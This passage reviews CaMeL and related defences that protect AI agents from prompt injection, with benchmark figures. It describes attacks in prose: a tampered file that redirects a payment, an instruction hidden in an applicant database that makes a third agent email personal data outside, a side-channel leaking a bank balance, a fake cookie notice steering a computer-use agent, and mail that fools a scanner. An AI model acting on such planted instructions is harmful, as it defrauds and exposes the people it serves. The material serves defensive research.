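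The set-ups differ, so only figures within a row are comparable. The last two rows isolate the effect of the rules, which stopped almost half of the runs that CaMeL could otherwise complete. Weak planning explains some of the other failures. In 22 of the 97 tasks that Nikolaou and colleagues ran, neither system's program did what the user wanted, and a stronger model might have written a better one. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters because it writes longer programs.

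CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* test. In the completed runs by Garby and colleagues, no attack succeeded with the rules on. With the rules off, attacks succeeded in one of 240 runs with GPT-5.2 and four of 382 with MiMo-v2.5.

In this benchmark, the rules stopped only about one percent of the attacks and nearly halved the number of completed tasks. This result probably understates their value, because AgentDojo is older than CaMeL and its attacks were not designed to get around a fixed program. A real attacker could concentrate on the data that the program uses. Some of the attacks might also have failed against these models without CaMeL.

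### CaMeL's successors

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's interpreter. In one, a program changes a value only if a bank balance is below a certain amount. CaMeL marks the value as secret if the program changes it, but not if the program skips the change. The unchanged value then reveals that the balance is at or above that amount, and CaMeL lets the program send it to anyone. The computer scientist Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. Unlike a misread instruction, the leak comes from a mistake in ordinary code, which programmers can find and correct.

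The researchers therefore wrote a new interpreter and used a proof-checking program to verify that it tracks such values correctly. Their agent, RANDORI, first runs its program in a simulation of the real environment. It can also approve certain uses of untrusted data before it has read any. With the tracking always on, RANDORI completed 31 to 36 of the 48 banking runs, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

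Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The user had told the agent to trust the file, so tracking where the data came from could not reveal the fraud. Forbidding the agent to approve untrusted data stopped the attack but also prevented some legitimate payments.

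CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any step runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring a security agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what the extension adds rather than how often CaMeL fails.

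CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent fetched the data, and a second summarised it and asked a third to send the summary to a colleague. The first two agents treated the hidden instruction as data. The third received the instruction as part of a request it trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

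The defense multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In its developers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest with the strongest models.

A fixed program is hardest to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made the planner prepare for many possible situations. The planner's programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a step but could influence which branch the program took, for example with a fake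 cookie notice that led the agent to a malicious website.

A scanner's verdict also decides which branch a program takes. Suppose a mail scanner uses CaMeL's design and sends each message to a quarantined model, which can return only "harmful" or "harmless". A hostile message can't make the scanner forward other people's mail or reveal a password. It may still cause the model to return "harmless", and the program will then deliver the message.
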